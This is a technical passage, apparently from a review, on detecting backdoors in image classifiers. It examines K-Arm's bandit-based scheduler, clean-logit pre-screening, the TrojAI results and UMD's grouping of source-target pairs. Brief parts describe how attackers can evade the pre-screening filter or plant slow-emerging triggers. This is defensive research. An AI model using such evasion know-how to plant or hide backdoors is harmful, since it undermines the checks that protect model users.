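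The formula keeps p constant throughout the scan, but in practice p should be low while the target's trigger is large and rise as the trigger shrinks. Using the average p underestimates the length of the scan, because a low p adds far more rounds than a high p removes. Suppose that, with 1,000 arms, p is 0.1 for the first ten of the target's 48 remaining rounds and 0.9 for the other 38. The selection phase takes about 203 rounds, but using the average p of 0.73 throughout gives only 93.

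The time per round also varies. A round on an arm whose trigger is shrinking quickly may end after an epoch or two, whereas a failed round always takes ten. The formula therefore probably overstates the time spent in rounds on the target and understates the time spent in rounds on stalled arms.

### Stopping on a clean model

The compute formula does not apply to a clean model, which has no target arm and therefore no p or R. On a clean model, the scanner runs until its time limit.

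The formula can at least suggest a reasonable limit. With 1,000 arms and p = 0.5, a target would need 137 selection rounds on average, and 170 would be enough in about 97% of scans. A scanner could therefore stop after 2,170 rounds, including the warm-up, instead of running the 50,000 needed to finish every arm. But the 97% figure depends on the assumed p. If the target's p stayed at 0.1, the target would get only about 12 of the 48 rounds it needs before the scan stopped, and the scanner would almost always miss it.

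In Shen and colleagues' own tests, K-Arm evidently stopped scanning clean models before the competition's time limit. Round 1 allowed 864 seconds per model, and K-Arm averaged 275 seconds over 1,000 training models, 468 of which were clean. If every clean model had taken the full 864 seconds, the average would have been above 400 seconds. A clean verdict from K-Arm therefore depends on whatever limit ended the scan early.

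### What the scheduler achieved on its own

Shen and colleagues tested whether the true target eventually stands out by tracking how its trigger size ranked among all arms in 100 backdoored models from each of the four training sets. The target ranked first in 60 to 70% of the models after the warm-up and in about 90% at the end. So the scheduler found many targets that an early cut might have discarded, such as the target in model #18, whose trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round.

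The four sets reached their plateau after different numbers of rounds, so no single longer warm-up would suit all of them. Shen and colleagues also point out that a warm-up of 20 rounds would require hundreds of epochs for every arm. In the remaining 10% or so of models, the target never ranked first.

The next table gives the scheduler's results without pre-screening or any test for natural features. The last column compares the scheduler's time with that of pre-selection on the same models.

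| Models | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Seconds per model | Speed relative to pre-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 276 | 1.8 times |
| TrojAI round 2 | 76% | 0.77 | 1,957 | 1.9 times |
| TrojAI round 3 | 79% | 0.80 | 1,740 | 2.0 times |
| TrojAI round 4 | 82% | 0.81 | 1,624 | 2.0 times |
| ImageNet, universal | 88% | 0.92 | 19,000 | 2.3 times |
| ImageNet, label-specific | 85% | 0.93 | 86,000 | 2.0 times |

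The scheduler was only about twice as fast as pre-selection, because both methods have to optimize every arm briefly. With 1,000 arms and a shortlist of 100, the appendix's formula for pre-selection gives 4,424 rounds, about twice K-Arm's 2,137. In rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, the scheduler alone still took around three times the competition's 600-second limit.

The gain in accuracy over pre-selection was larger, at 19 to 27 percentage points across the four TrojAI rounds. In round 1 the scheduler was also more accurate than the exhaustive scan (90% against 72%) and took less than half the time. K-Arm spends less effort on clean labels, so it is less likely to find natural features there. Its fixed threshold may also have helped, because an outlier test is unreliable with only five labels.

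About 70% of the models in rounds 2 to 4 were clean once filter backdoors were excluded, so calling every model clean would have scored about 70%. The scheduler averaged 79%. Accuracy can be misleading with this mix of models. ABS, an earlier scanner that searches for suspicious neurons and inverts triggers from them, scored 79% in round 4, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.55, which is close to guessing. The scheduler's areas of 0.77 to 0.81 are better evidence than its accuracy that it could tell clean models from backdoored ones.

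Lost targets can explain only a small part of the errors. If 30% of the models are backdoored and the scheduler loses the target in 10% of those, this accounts for about three of the 21 percentage points of error. The other errors must come from clean models with small natural triggers, or from backdoored models whose trigger ranked first but stayed above the threshold. Natural triggers seem to be the larger problem, because accuracy rose by about ten points when Shen and colleagues added a test for them.

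ABS was also faster than the scheduler alone in rounds 2 to 4. On the universal ImageNet backdoors, it took 4,900 seconds and classified every model correctly. K-Arm needed pre-screening to be faster than ABS in these cases. On the label-specific ImageNet models, ABS again classified every model correctly but took 389,000 seconds, more than four times as long as the scheduler.

The ImageNet accuracy of 88% is impossible with 14 models, since 12 correct would be 86% and 13 would be 93%. The label-specific time, like the pre-selection time, seems too short for scans of all 999,000 pairs, since 86,000 seconds would leave only about 0.04 seconds for each warm-up round.

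### Asking whether any arm passes a threshold

K-Arm uses a selection rule from the bandit literature, but without the guarantees. The formal problem closest to a backdoor scan is 1-identification, which Li and Cheung (2026) define in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*. There are K arms, and each has noisy rewards with a fixed but unknown average. The learner must either name one arm whose average is above a known threshold or answer "None", and the probability of a wrong answer must be at most δ.

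In a scan, a high payout would correspond to a small trigger, the threshold to a trigger size of 300, and "None" to the verdict that the model is clean. Like a scanner, the learner does not need to find the best arm, since any arm that passes the threshold is enough. Treating the threshold as one more arm and then searching for the best arm is known to waste pulls, because it compares arms whose order does not matter.

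The results show why clean models are the expensive case. When no arm passes, the number of pulls needed is roughly

log(1/δ) · Σ 2/Δₐ²

where Δₐ is the distance between arm a's average and the threshold, and the sum runs over all K arms. The learner has to rule out each one with high confidence. When exactly one arm passes, only the pulls that confirm this arm are multiplied by log(1/δ). The learner still has to search through the others, but with much less confidence about each. For example, lowering the permitted error from 1% to 0.01% doubles log(1/δ). That doubles the cost of a correct "None", but when one arm passes it doubles only the cost of confirming that arm.

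These guarantees do not carry over to trigger inversion, because they require each pull to be a new sample with the same fixed average. The error in the mean of n samples shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, so after enough pulls the learner can be almost certain that an arm's average lies below the threshold. In trigger inversion, each round changes the arm. The trigger size after round five is an intermediate value, and averaging it with the size after round four would not improve the estimate of the final size. The learner doesn't know how much further the trigger will shrink, and measuring the current size again would not resolve this.

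### Successive halving

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, study arms that behave more like optimization runs. They wanted to choose training settings for a machine learning model without training every version to the end. Each arm has a sequence of losses that eventually settles at a final value, at a rate the learner does not know. They show that under these conditions the learner can never confirm or rule out that an arm is the best one, because an arm whose loss has been flat for a long time might still improve.

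A backdoor scanner is in a slightly better position because it has an absolute threshold. Once it finds a working trigger of size 200, it has confirmed that a small trigger exists, whatever happens on the other arms. This doesn't show that someone planted the trigger, since Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural Trojans" on their own, which attackers could exploit just like planted ones. To call a model clean, the scanner must rule out every arm, and it cannot rule out an arm without finishing the search on it.

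The method that Jamieson and Talwalkar recommend is successive halving. It splits the budget into equal phases. In each phase, all remaining arms get the same number of pulls, and at the end the worse half drops out. A version for 1,000 arms that need 50 rounds each could look like this:

| Phase | Arms | Further rounds per arm | Rounds per arm so far | Cost of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
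| 2 | 500 | 4 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 8 | 14 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 16 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 62 | 20 | 50 | 1,240 |

Successive halving takes 9,240 rounds in total, more than four times the number expected for K-Arm but less than a fifth of a full scan. The total is the same for clean and backdoored models, so calculating it doesn't require a guess about p. The cuts are gentler than pre-selection's, since the target only has to be in the better half after two rounds and in the better quarter after six, but they are still final. The target in model #18, whose trigger was larger than many others until round five, could easily drop out in the first two phases, whereas K-Arm could return to it. Shen and colleagues did not include successive halving among their baselines, so it is unclear which approach would find more backdoors in the same time.

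Jamieson and Talwalkar prove a guarantee for this method. If the final values of two arms differ by some gap, the arms are certain to be in their final order once each is less than half that gap from its own final value. They use this condition to calculate a budget that is always large enough to find the best arm.

That budget can be too large to be useful for backdoor scanning. Suppose a planted trigger ends at size 100, all 999 clean triggers end at 1,100, and every arm needs ten rounds to get within 500 of its final size. The budget required for the guarantee is then 2 × 10 × 1,000 × 11 = 220,000 rounds, more than four times the number needed to finish every arm. Halving may work well with far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Calculating the budget also requires knowing in advance how quickly triggers settle.

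### Assuming diminishing returns

A guarantee with a smaller budget requires an assumption about how runs progress. Mussi and colleagues assume that each pull improves an arm by no more than the previous pull did. Apart from noise, an arm's recent progress then limits how much it can still improve. If a trigger of size 2,000 is shrinking by 20 per round and has 48 rounds left, it cannot end below 1,040, so a scanner with a threshold of 300 could safely drop it.

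Under this assumption, Mussi and colleagues prove that their methods are likely to find the best arm if the budget is large enough, and that every method needs a large budget. It is doubtful whether trigger sizes meet the assumption. Neural Cleanse, for example, raises the weight on trigger size while a run is succeeding, so a trigger can start to shrink faster. A scanner that had already dropped the arm would miss the faster shrinkage.

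Even with diminishing returns, a randomized method choosing among k arms can guarantee only about 1/√k of the total reward that the best arm alone would have earned, or roughly 3% for 1,000 arms (summarised in Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*). *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) presents a method that reaches this level if it is given the best arm's highest reward in advance.

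In the hard cases, most arms improve for a while and then level off, while one keeps improving. The learner has to play each arm for some time before it can tell the difference. Shen and colleagues describe a similar pattern for clean and target labels, in which clean triggers shrink early and then stall. The comparison is loose because a scanner does not collect rewards along the way.

Blum and colleagues get better guarantees when arms make more of their progress early. Their method plays an arm until its reward falls below a rising curve, then abandons it. The shape of the curve can be learned from earlier problems of the same kind. They also describe a hybrid that finds the exact best arm on well-behaved problems and keeps the worst-case guarantee on the others.

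The same approach might suit backdoor scanners. TrojAI released about 1,000 labelled training models per round, and a scanner's designer could record how trigger sizes change during the search on these models and learn when to drop an arm. K-Arm instead uses hand-picked values of ε and β. A learned rule would depend on new models behaving like the training models, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to plant a trigger that is slow to emerge.

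## K-Arm: discarding candidates by clean-image scores

K-Arm's warm-up takes up almost the whole scan time on a model with many classes. Shen and colleagues shorten it with pre-screening, which discards most arms beforehand using only the model's scores on clean images.

These scores are the logits. A classifier computes one logit per label, converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the label with the highest probability. A single pass of an image through the network produces the logits for all N labels, so running the clean images through the network once is enough to evaluate every universal and label-specific arm. With 1,000 classes and 20 images per class, this takes 20,000 passes, one per image. Even one epoch of trigger inversion on the same images takes more computation, since it also needs gradients.

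### Why poisoning affects clean images

Suppose an attacker stamps a small yellow square onto many images of stop signs in the training data and relabels them as speed limit signs. Each image still shows a red octagon. Training raises the speed limit logit for everything in the image, so the network learns to associate both the octagon and the square with that label. Shen and colleagues argue that this leaves the logit of the target label, here the speed limit sign, consistently higher than those of other labels on clean images.

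The clean stop signs in the training data counteract this because they carry the correct label. They keep "stop" in first place but have little influence on which label comes second. If the logit for "stop" is 7 above the next one, the runner-up has a probability of at most about 0.1%. Training corrects each logit in proportion to the error in its probability, so it barely lowers the runner-up any further. The speed limit label can therefore stay in second place without reducing accuracy on clean images.

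Models also give high logits to classes that look like the true class. A clean model may well rank "80 km/h" second on pictures of a 60 km/h sign. K-Arm therefore uses high logits only to choose which arms to optimize, and it must still find a small trigger before it reports a backdoor.

### The rule and an example

For each clean image, the filter finds the labels whose logits are in the top quarter. It keeps a label as a possible universal target if the label is in the top quarter for at least 65% of all images. It keeps a source-target pair if the target is in the top quarter for at least 90% of the source class's images.

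Suppose a model recognises eight traffic signs, the scanner has ten images of each, and an attacker has planted a backdoor from stop signs to speed limit signs. With eight labels, the top 25% is the top two. The counts below are invented.

| Label | Stop sign images with the label in the top two (of 10) | All images with the label in the top two (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 18 (23%) |
| Speed limit | 9 | 25 (31%) |
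| No entry | 1 | 24 (30%) |
| Give way | 0 | 21 (26%) |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 18 (23%) |

The filter keeps the pair from stop to speed limit, which just reaches 90%, and drops the other six pairs that start from stop signs. It keeps no universal target, because even the speed limit label reaches only 31%. With a universal backdoor, the speed limit label might come second on 48 of the 70 images from other classes. Counting its own ten images, it would then reach 58 of 80, or 73%, and pass.

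The percentages in the last column average 25% because every image has exactly two of the eight labels in its top two. Therefore, at most 25/65 of the labels, or 38%, can pass the universal test, and at most about 28% of the pairs can pass the test for pairs. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the filter kept 2% of the labels and 4% of the pairs.

The rule can fail on models with very few classes. A quarter of five labels is 1.25. If the code rounds this down, the top group has only one place, which the image's own class nearly always takes, and the filter discards every pair. Rounding up or skipping the filter on such models avoids this. Shen and colleagues give no result with the filter for round 1 of TrojAI, where every model has five classes and filtering has little to gain, but some models in rounds 2 and 3 have just as few classes.

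### How much time it saves

The table shows the results after Shen and colleagues added the filter to the scheduler, and then after they added a test that optimizes each pair in both directions (explained below). Times are in seconds per model.

| Models | Scheduler alone | With the filter | With the filter and the two-direction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 76%, 1,957 s | 75%, 141 s | 89%, 341 s |
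| TrojAI round 3 | 79%, 1,740 s | 79%, 166 s | 91%, 291 s |
| TrojAI round 4 | 82%, 1,624 s | 80%, 111 s | 89%, 204 s |
| ImageNet, universal | 88%, 19,000 s | 100%, 224 s | none given |
| ImageNet, label-specific | 85%, 86,000 s | 85%, 2,000 s | 100%, 4,000 s |

On the TrojAI models, the filter made the scan 10 to 15 times faster and lowered accuracy by at most two points. It also brought the scan well within the competition's 600-second limit.

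The small drop in accuracy may understate how many backdoors the filter causes K-Arm to miss. The filter can cause a miss by discarding the true arm, but it can also prevent a false alarm by discarding a clean arm with a small natural trigger, and the drop in accuracy reflects only the difference between these two effects. Since about 30% of these models had a backdoor, a two-point drop would mean the filter caused misses on roughly 7% of the backdoored models if it prevented no false alarms, and on more if it prevented some.

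For universal backdoors on ImageNet, the filter reduced the 1,000 labels to 20, and the scan became 85 times faster. Fewer arms cannot explain all of this speedup, because under the previous section's assumptions, the formula for the number of rounds gives 2,137 for 1,000 arms and 172 for 20, a factor of about 12. The rest may come from the scheduler picking the target more often when there are only 19 other arms, or from the scan stopping once the trigger fell below the size threshold, which can take far fewer than the 50 rounds in the formula.

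K-Arm with the filter classified all 14 models in this set correctly, as ABS did, and was more than 20 times faster than ABS. The scheduler alone misclassified one or two of them, since its reported accuracy of 88% falls between 12 and 13 correct out of 14. Finding all seven backdoored models is weak evidence about how often the filter discards the true target. A filter that discarded it 35% of the time would still find all seven about 5% of the time.

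The explanation about relabelled stop signs does not directly apply to the label-specific ImageNet backdoors, because that attack does not change any training labels. The full version of K-Arm still classified all 13 models correctly, so the filter must have left at least one arm with a small trigger in each of the six backdoored models.

Like the earlier times for label-specific scans, the 2,000 seconds for this set seem too short. ImageNet's classes include about 120 dog breeds. On a picture of one breed, the other breeds should nearly always be among the 250 labels with the highest logits, so most of the roughly 14,000 pairs of breeds would pass the filter. Two warm-up rounds per pair would make about 28,000 rounds, which would leave only 0.07 seconds for each. It would be unwise to treat 2,000 seconds as the time a complete search takes.

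### A true pair that the filter dropped

In model #18 from round 4, the backdoor redirects images of class 14 to class 8. This may not be the model #18 in the previous section, since Shen and colleagues do not say which round that one came from. The model has 19 classes and therefore 342 pairs. The filter kept 13 pairs, but not the true one, because the logit for class 8 was in the top 25% for only 60% of the class 14 images. K-Arm therefore never optimized the true pair. It found no trigger below the threshold on the pairs it kept and reported the model as clean.

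The scheduler cannot correct this kind of mistake, because it chooses only among the arms that the filter keeps. Pre-selection has the same limitation.

The small number of images may have contributed to the miss. Round 4 provides two to five images per class, so 60% must mean three out of five, and a 90% requirement means that every image has to pass. A target that is in the top group for 95% of the source class's images in the long run would meet the requirement 92% of the time with 20 images, as in some round 2 models, but only 77% of the time with five.

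On 40 models from round 2, half with universal backdoors and half with label-specific ones, Shen and colleagues tried defining the top group as the highest-scoring 15%, 25% or 35% of labels. At 15%, the filter discarded some true targets and detection got worse. At 35%, it kept more of them, but the scan took longer. On a model with 20 labels, the top group has three, five or seven places, and the image's own class normally takes one. At 15%, a target therefore has to rank in the top two of the other 19 labels.

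The required share of images mattered less. Shen and colleagues varied it from 55% to 75% for universal backdoors and from 70% to 90% for label-specific ones, and accuracy and time stayed fairly stable. A planted target is probably in the top group for nearly every image and an ordinary label for few, so most labels are far from the cutoff. Model #18 is an exception, since even 70%, the most lenient setting tested for pairs, would have dropped its true pair.

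### Backdoors with changing triggers, and attacks on the filter

The clean-image scores can also reveal some backdoors missed by trigger inversion. In an input-aware dynamic attack, the trigger differs for every image, so there may be no single small pattern for the optimizer to find. Shen and colleagues scanned eight models with such backdoors, four trained on traffic signs and four on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They mixed each group with four clean models.

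For this test they used the filter as the detector and set the required share of images at 70%. It identified the target label in every backdoored model and flagged none of the clean ones. In the two models whose results they plot, the target's share was 35% higher than that of any other label. The test covered only 16 models, but it suggests that the scores contain more information than K-Arm needs to discard arms.

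An attacker who knows about the filter can try to evade it. Shen and colleagues tested such attacks at several strengths on ten CIFAR-10 models. At the strongest setting where the backdoor still worked, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 40%, and the filter kept the true target in only half of the models. Accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. At a milder setting, accuracy was 71.4% and K-Arm still detected 70% of the backdoors.

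In these experiments, one way of evading the filter reduced the accuracy of small models that were only modestly accurate to begin with. Other ways of evading it might reduce accuracy less. Shen and colleagues left attacks on the scheduler or the optimizer to future work.

### Checking a pair in both directions

The filter does little to remove false alarms caused by natural features, and may even increase their share among the remaining candidates. When two classes look alike, clean images of one get high logits for the other, so the pair tends to pass. Such a pair is also likely to have a small natural trigger, because little has to change to turn an image of one class into the other.

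Shen and colleagues deal with this by optimizing each pair in both directions. If two classes are similar, a small pattern should be enough to turn A into B, and another to turn B into A. In a clean model from round 4, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the model classify images of class 4 as class 20. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign, and the pattern for the opposite direction was about equally small. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. In another round 4 model, a small trigger redirected class 13 to class 1, but redirecting class 1 to class 13 was much harder.

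K-Arm builds this comparison into the choice of arm. It divides the pair's ordinary score by the score for the opposite direction:

score(s → t) = A(s → t) / A(t → s)

Here s is the source class, t is the target label, and A is the score from the previous section, which is higher when triggers are small and shrink steadily. Late in the scan, when the triggers have almost stopped shrinking, the ratio is roughly the size of the reverse trigger divided by the size of the forward one. If the reverse trigger has a size of 300 and the forward one 250, the ratio is 1.2. If the reverse trigger has a size of 2,000 instead, the ratio is 8, and the scheduler strongly favors the pair.

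The sign error in the printed score matters more here because A can be negative as printed, and dividing one negative score by another gives a positive ratio, so two unpromising directions could look like a good candidate. With the sign corrected, both scores stay positive.

The comparison affects which pairs get more rounds. When a natural pair has a ratio near 1, K-Arm seldom picks it by score, so its trigger is less likely to shrink below the threshold and cause a false alarm. K-Arm uses the test only for label-specific backdoors. Shen and colleagues consider such false alarms rare for universal backdoors, where one small natural pattern would have to redirect images of all the other classes to the same label.

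Adding the test raised accuracy by 14 points in round 2, 12 in round 3 and 9 in round 4. It also doubled the average time over the three rounds, from 139 to 278 seconds, as one would expect from optimizing two triggers per pair. Even so, the complete system was at least five times faster than the scheduler alone. On the label-specific ImageNet models, accuracy rose from 85% (11 of 13 models) to 100%.

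The test can miss backdoors between similar classes. In model #22 from round 2, the source and target signs differ only in the symbol at the centre. The forward and reverse triggers shrank at the same pace, so the ratio stayed close to 1 and K-Arm rarely picked the true pair. It spent most of its rounds on a different pair, whose trigger never became small enough, and reported the model as clean. Backdoors between similar classes can be as harmful as any others. For example, two speed limit signs may differ by a single digit but require very different speeds.

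Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue group behind K-Arm, compares changes inside the network rather than trigger sizes. According to Reese and colleagues' final report on the TrojAI programme, Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the neurons that distinguish clean source images from the same images with the trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural.

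This should help with cases like model #22, because the neurons that respond to an unrelated coloured polygon may not be the ones that distinguish the two signs. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved ABS's accuracy by 17 to 41% and Neural Cleanse's by 25%. They give no result for Ex-Ray combined with K-Arm.

### Results in the competition

When Shen and colleagues submitted their paper in early 2021, K-Arm ranked first in two of the four image rounds and second in the other two.

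| Round | Loss | Area under the ROC curve | Seconds per model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 290 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 290 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 232 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 201 | 2 |

The ranking depends on cross-entropy loss. Each scanner reports the probability that a model has a backdoor, and the loss penalises wrong answers, most heavily when they are confident. A program that answered 50% for every model would have a loss of 0.69. The organisers set a target of 0.348, roughly the loss of a scanner that reports 89% confidence in every answer and is right 89% of the time. ABS had losses between 0.76 and 0.87 in rounds 2 to 4, worse than always answering 50%, and Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round.

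K-Arm met the target in three of the four rounds and narrowly missed it in round 2. According to the paper's introduction, it met the target in all four, which contradicts the results section.

The software submitted to the leaderboard must have detected Instagram-filter backdoors in some way that the K-Arm paper does not describe. Shen and colleagues place these backdoors outside the scope of K-Arm, but 889 of the 1,560 backdoored training models in rounds 2 to 4 (57%) have them, and the test models come from the same distribution. A scanner that scored 0.9 on the other backdoors and guessed on these would have an overall area under the curve of about 0.67, far below the reported 0.90.

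Reese and colleagues list similar final results for the Purdue team, with areas of 0.90 to 0.92 and losses of 0.30 to 0.34 over the same rounds. These figures are for the team's submissions and may reflect later additions as well as K-Arm. According to the report, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse but improved accuracy only slightly. The K-Arm paper claims larger accuracy gains, of 20 and 31%.

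The programme's evaluators also found that the two leading teams' detection accuracy in round 4 varied by about five points with the number of classes in a model. The Purdue team's detectors were less accurate on models with few classes, and those of SRI, a research institute, on models with many. Reese and colleagues attributed this difference to the teams' methods rather than to any inherent difficulty.

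In a later image round in 2022, detectors from six teams averaged 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Some of these detectors did not use trigger inversion, so the result is weak evidence about K-Arm itself. It does suggest that models with more classes are not necessarily harder to classify correctly, even though scanning them exhaustively takes longer.

The report contradicts itself on whether heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to find, as the reasoning behind the filter implies it should. The evaluators found that accuracy in round 4 varied by about eight points with the fraction of training images that contained the trigger. Their discussion says that detection became harder as this fraction rose, but their conclusions say that models with lower fractions were the difficult ones. Neither statement separates the effect on the filter from the effect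 on the rest of the scanner.

The Purdue group later used a similar first step in ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image. The search is even larger for these models because the trigger can affect any of the boxes they draw around objects. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a ten-minute limit.

ODSCAN first uses clean images to select a few source-target pairs, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. Over 594 models it was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. It also narrows down the boxes during optimization and restricts triggers to polygons, so selecting pairs at the start accounts for only part of the improvement.

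## UMD: inferring a set of source-target pairs together

K-Arm reports a backdoor once a single arm has a small enough trigger. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead looks for a group of source-target pairs that share one trigger and tests the whole group at once.

UMD is designed for a broad family of backdoors called X2X attacks. The attacker plants one trigger, picks any number of source classes and gives each of them a target label. For example, the same sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs and speed limit signs as no entry signs. Two source classes can share a target, but one source class cannot have two targets, because the model gives each stamped image only one label. An X2X attack on a classifier with N classes therefore involves at most N pairs.

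Universal backdoors, label-specific backdoors and all-to-all attacks are special cases of this family. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a source, and in the UMD experiments each class is also the target of exactly one other class. The attacker only has to poison the training data, as with an ordinary backdoor.

### Why a scan by target label misses these backdoors

Suppose a ten-class model has an all-to-all backdoor. A universal run for one target label stamps images from the other nine classes, but the planted trigger sends only one of those classes to that label. So the trigger works on 11% of the images, and the run can miss this backdoor as it can miss a label-specific one. With 43 classes, the trigger works on only 2%.

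Even if every run recovered the trigger, the outlier test of Neural Cleanse would find nothing unusual, because all ten labels are targets.

Scanning by pair helps with both problems. Each run uses images from one source class, and most pairs stay clean, since an X2X attack affects at most 10 of the 90 pairs in a ten-class model. But single pairs often have small natural triggers. When Xiang and colleagues applied an outlier test to the trigger sizes of all pairs, it flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models, so they needed evidence besides trigger size.

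### How UMD finds the group

UMD first inverts a trigger for every source-target pair, using 10 or 20 clean images per class. It requires a 90% success rate instead of 99%, because the planted trigger's success rate in an all-to-all attack rarely exceeds the model's accuracy on clean images. The model has to recognise the source class before it can give the matching target.

Next, UMD tries each pair's trigger on the other pairs. The transferability T(a, b) from pair a to pair b is the share of clean images from b's source class that the model assigns to b's target label after a's trigger is added. Backdoor pairs share one planted trigger, so a pattern recovered from one should also work on the others. A natural trigger should transfer poorly. For example, adding a dog's nose to images of cats may make the model classify them as dogs, but adding it to images of trucks will not make the model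 classify them as ships. Xiang and colleagues prove that, for a perfect attack and perfect inversion, a backdoor pair's trigger transfers to another backdoor pair at least as well as to a clean pair.

UMD then looks for the group A of pairs with the highest score

H(A) = (lowest average transferability between one member and the rest) − (highest average transferability from A to one outside pair)

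The first part averages both directions, from the member to the others and back. Every pair in the group must have a different source class. Checking all groups would take too long, so UMD starts with the two pairs with the highest transferability and adds one pair at a time, always the one that gives the highest H. It stops at N pairs and keeps the group size that scored best. It repeats the procedure from five starting points to avoid a bad start.

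Suppose a model has four classes and a backdoor that sends class 1 to 2, class 2 to 3 and class 3 to 1. Class 4 is not part of the attack, but the pair 4→3 has a small natural trigger. The table gives invented transferability values for four of the 12 pairs. Assume the highest average among the other eight pairs is 0.1.

| Trigger found for | Tried on 1→2 | Tried on 2→3 | Tried on 3→1 | Tried on 4→3 |
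|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2→3 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3→1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| 4→3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | – |

Suppose UMD starts with 1→2 and 2→3. Each pair's trigger works on the other pair 90% of the time, but it works equally well on 3→1, which is not yet in the set, so H is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Adding 3→1 raises H to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The only source class left is 4, and adding 4→3 lowers the first part of H to 0.12 and H itself to 0.02, so UMD keeps the three true pairs. Without the second part of H, adding 3→1 would not have raised H, and UMD would have stopped at two pairs.

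UMD selects a group in clean models too, so it still has to test whether the group is suspicious. It compares the trigger sizes z inside the group with those outside:

r = (median of 1/z inside − median of 1/z outside) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/z outside)

Small triggers give large values of the reciprocal 1/z. Suppose the three true pairs have sizes 15, 16 and 17, the natural trigger has size 14, and the other eight range from 45 to 65, with a typical value of about 52. Then r is roughly 15, far above the threshold of 2.5 for nine outside pairs. In a clean model, the group might contain the natural trigger and two ordinary ones of sizes 50 and 55. The group's median size would then be 50, which is ordinary, so the model would pass.

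The threshold rises with the number of outside pairs n:

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/n))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the largest of n random normal values is below θ 95% of the time. For groups of the maximum size, θ is about 3.2 with ten classes, 4.0 with 43 and 5.3 with 1,000. Neural Cleanse uses a fixed cutoff that does not adjust for n.

The printed algorithm considers only groups of three or more pairs, although the paper's text mentions a minimum of two. For an attack with two pairs, a group of three would include one clean pair, but the median would still come from a backdoor pair.

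### Detection rates

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, images of 43 German traffic signs, or Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). Half of the attack designs used a faint X-shaped change across the image, and the other half used a small patch, but two patch attacks on Imagenette failed and were excluded. They also tested ten clean models per data set.

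| Data set | Neural Cleanse, universal | Neural Cleanse, all-to-all | K-Arm, universal | K-Arm, all-to-all | UMD, universal | UMD, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 30% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| Traffic signs | 85% | 35% | 100% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Imagenette | 85% | 15% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The experiments also included attacks with two to 40 pairs. Across all attack types, UMD detected 91% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10, 91% on the traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette. K-Arm, the best of the five baselines, detected 74%, 87% and 77%. K-Arm needs only one pair with a small trigger, and any pair in an X2X attack can have one.

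The comparison favours K-Arm in one respect, because its size threshold came from models whose status the researchers already knew, while UMD used no labelled models. But it also favours UMD, which had a higher false alarm rate. The researchers set K-Arm's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of clean models, whereas UMD flagged four of 30, or 13%. Some excess was likely, because UMD runs once for each trigger type and reports a backdoor if either run finds one, so two runs that each allow 5% false alarms allow almost 10% together. At the strictest setting on Imagenette, UMD flagged no clean models, but its average detection rate fell to 75%, slightly below K-Arm's. Its four-point lead on the traffic signs could also shrink at equal false alarm rates. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since it still detected 89% there at the strictest setting, although it still flagged one clean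 model.

The grouping step helps reduce false positives. UMD flagged one of the ten clean CIFAR-10 models. A version that checked whether a suspicious pair had high transferability, but did not form groups, flagged six, and a detector that used only trigger sizes flagged all ten.

Using more clean images can make the grouping worse. A trigger that works on many images may contain real features of its target class, in which case it also works on other pairs with the same target. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 or more images per class and halving the number if triggers transfer between too many pairs. Each change requires inverting every trigger again.

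UMD also detected eight of ten label-specific backdoors, which have only one planted pair. It could do this because the trigger also redirects images of classes the attacker did not choose, a side effect called collateral damage. Some of these extra pairs had success rates above 80%, so UMD had a group to find. An attacker can suppress the effect by training on triggered images of other classes with their correct labels, as the TrojAI test team did. UMD would then have only one true pair to find, and taking the median over a larger group would probably hide it.

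### The number of inversions and comparisons

UMD inverts a trigger for each of the N(N − 1) source-target pairs, then calculates a transferability value for every ordered combination of two pairs. The number of inversions grows as N², and the number of transferability values grows as N⁴.

| Classes (N) | Inversions | Transferability values | Combinations of a trigger and a source class |
|---|---|---|---|
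| 10 | 90 | 8,010 | 900 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 3,259,830 | 77,658 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 998 billion | 999 million |

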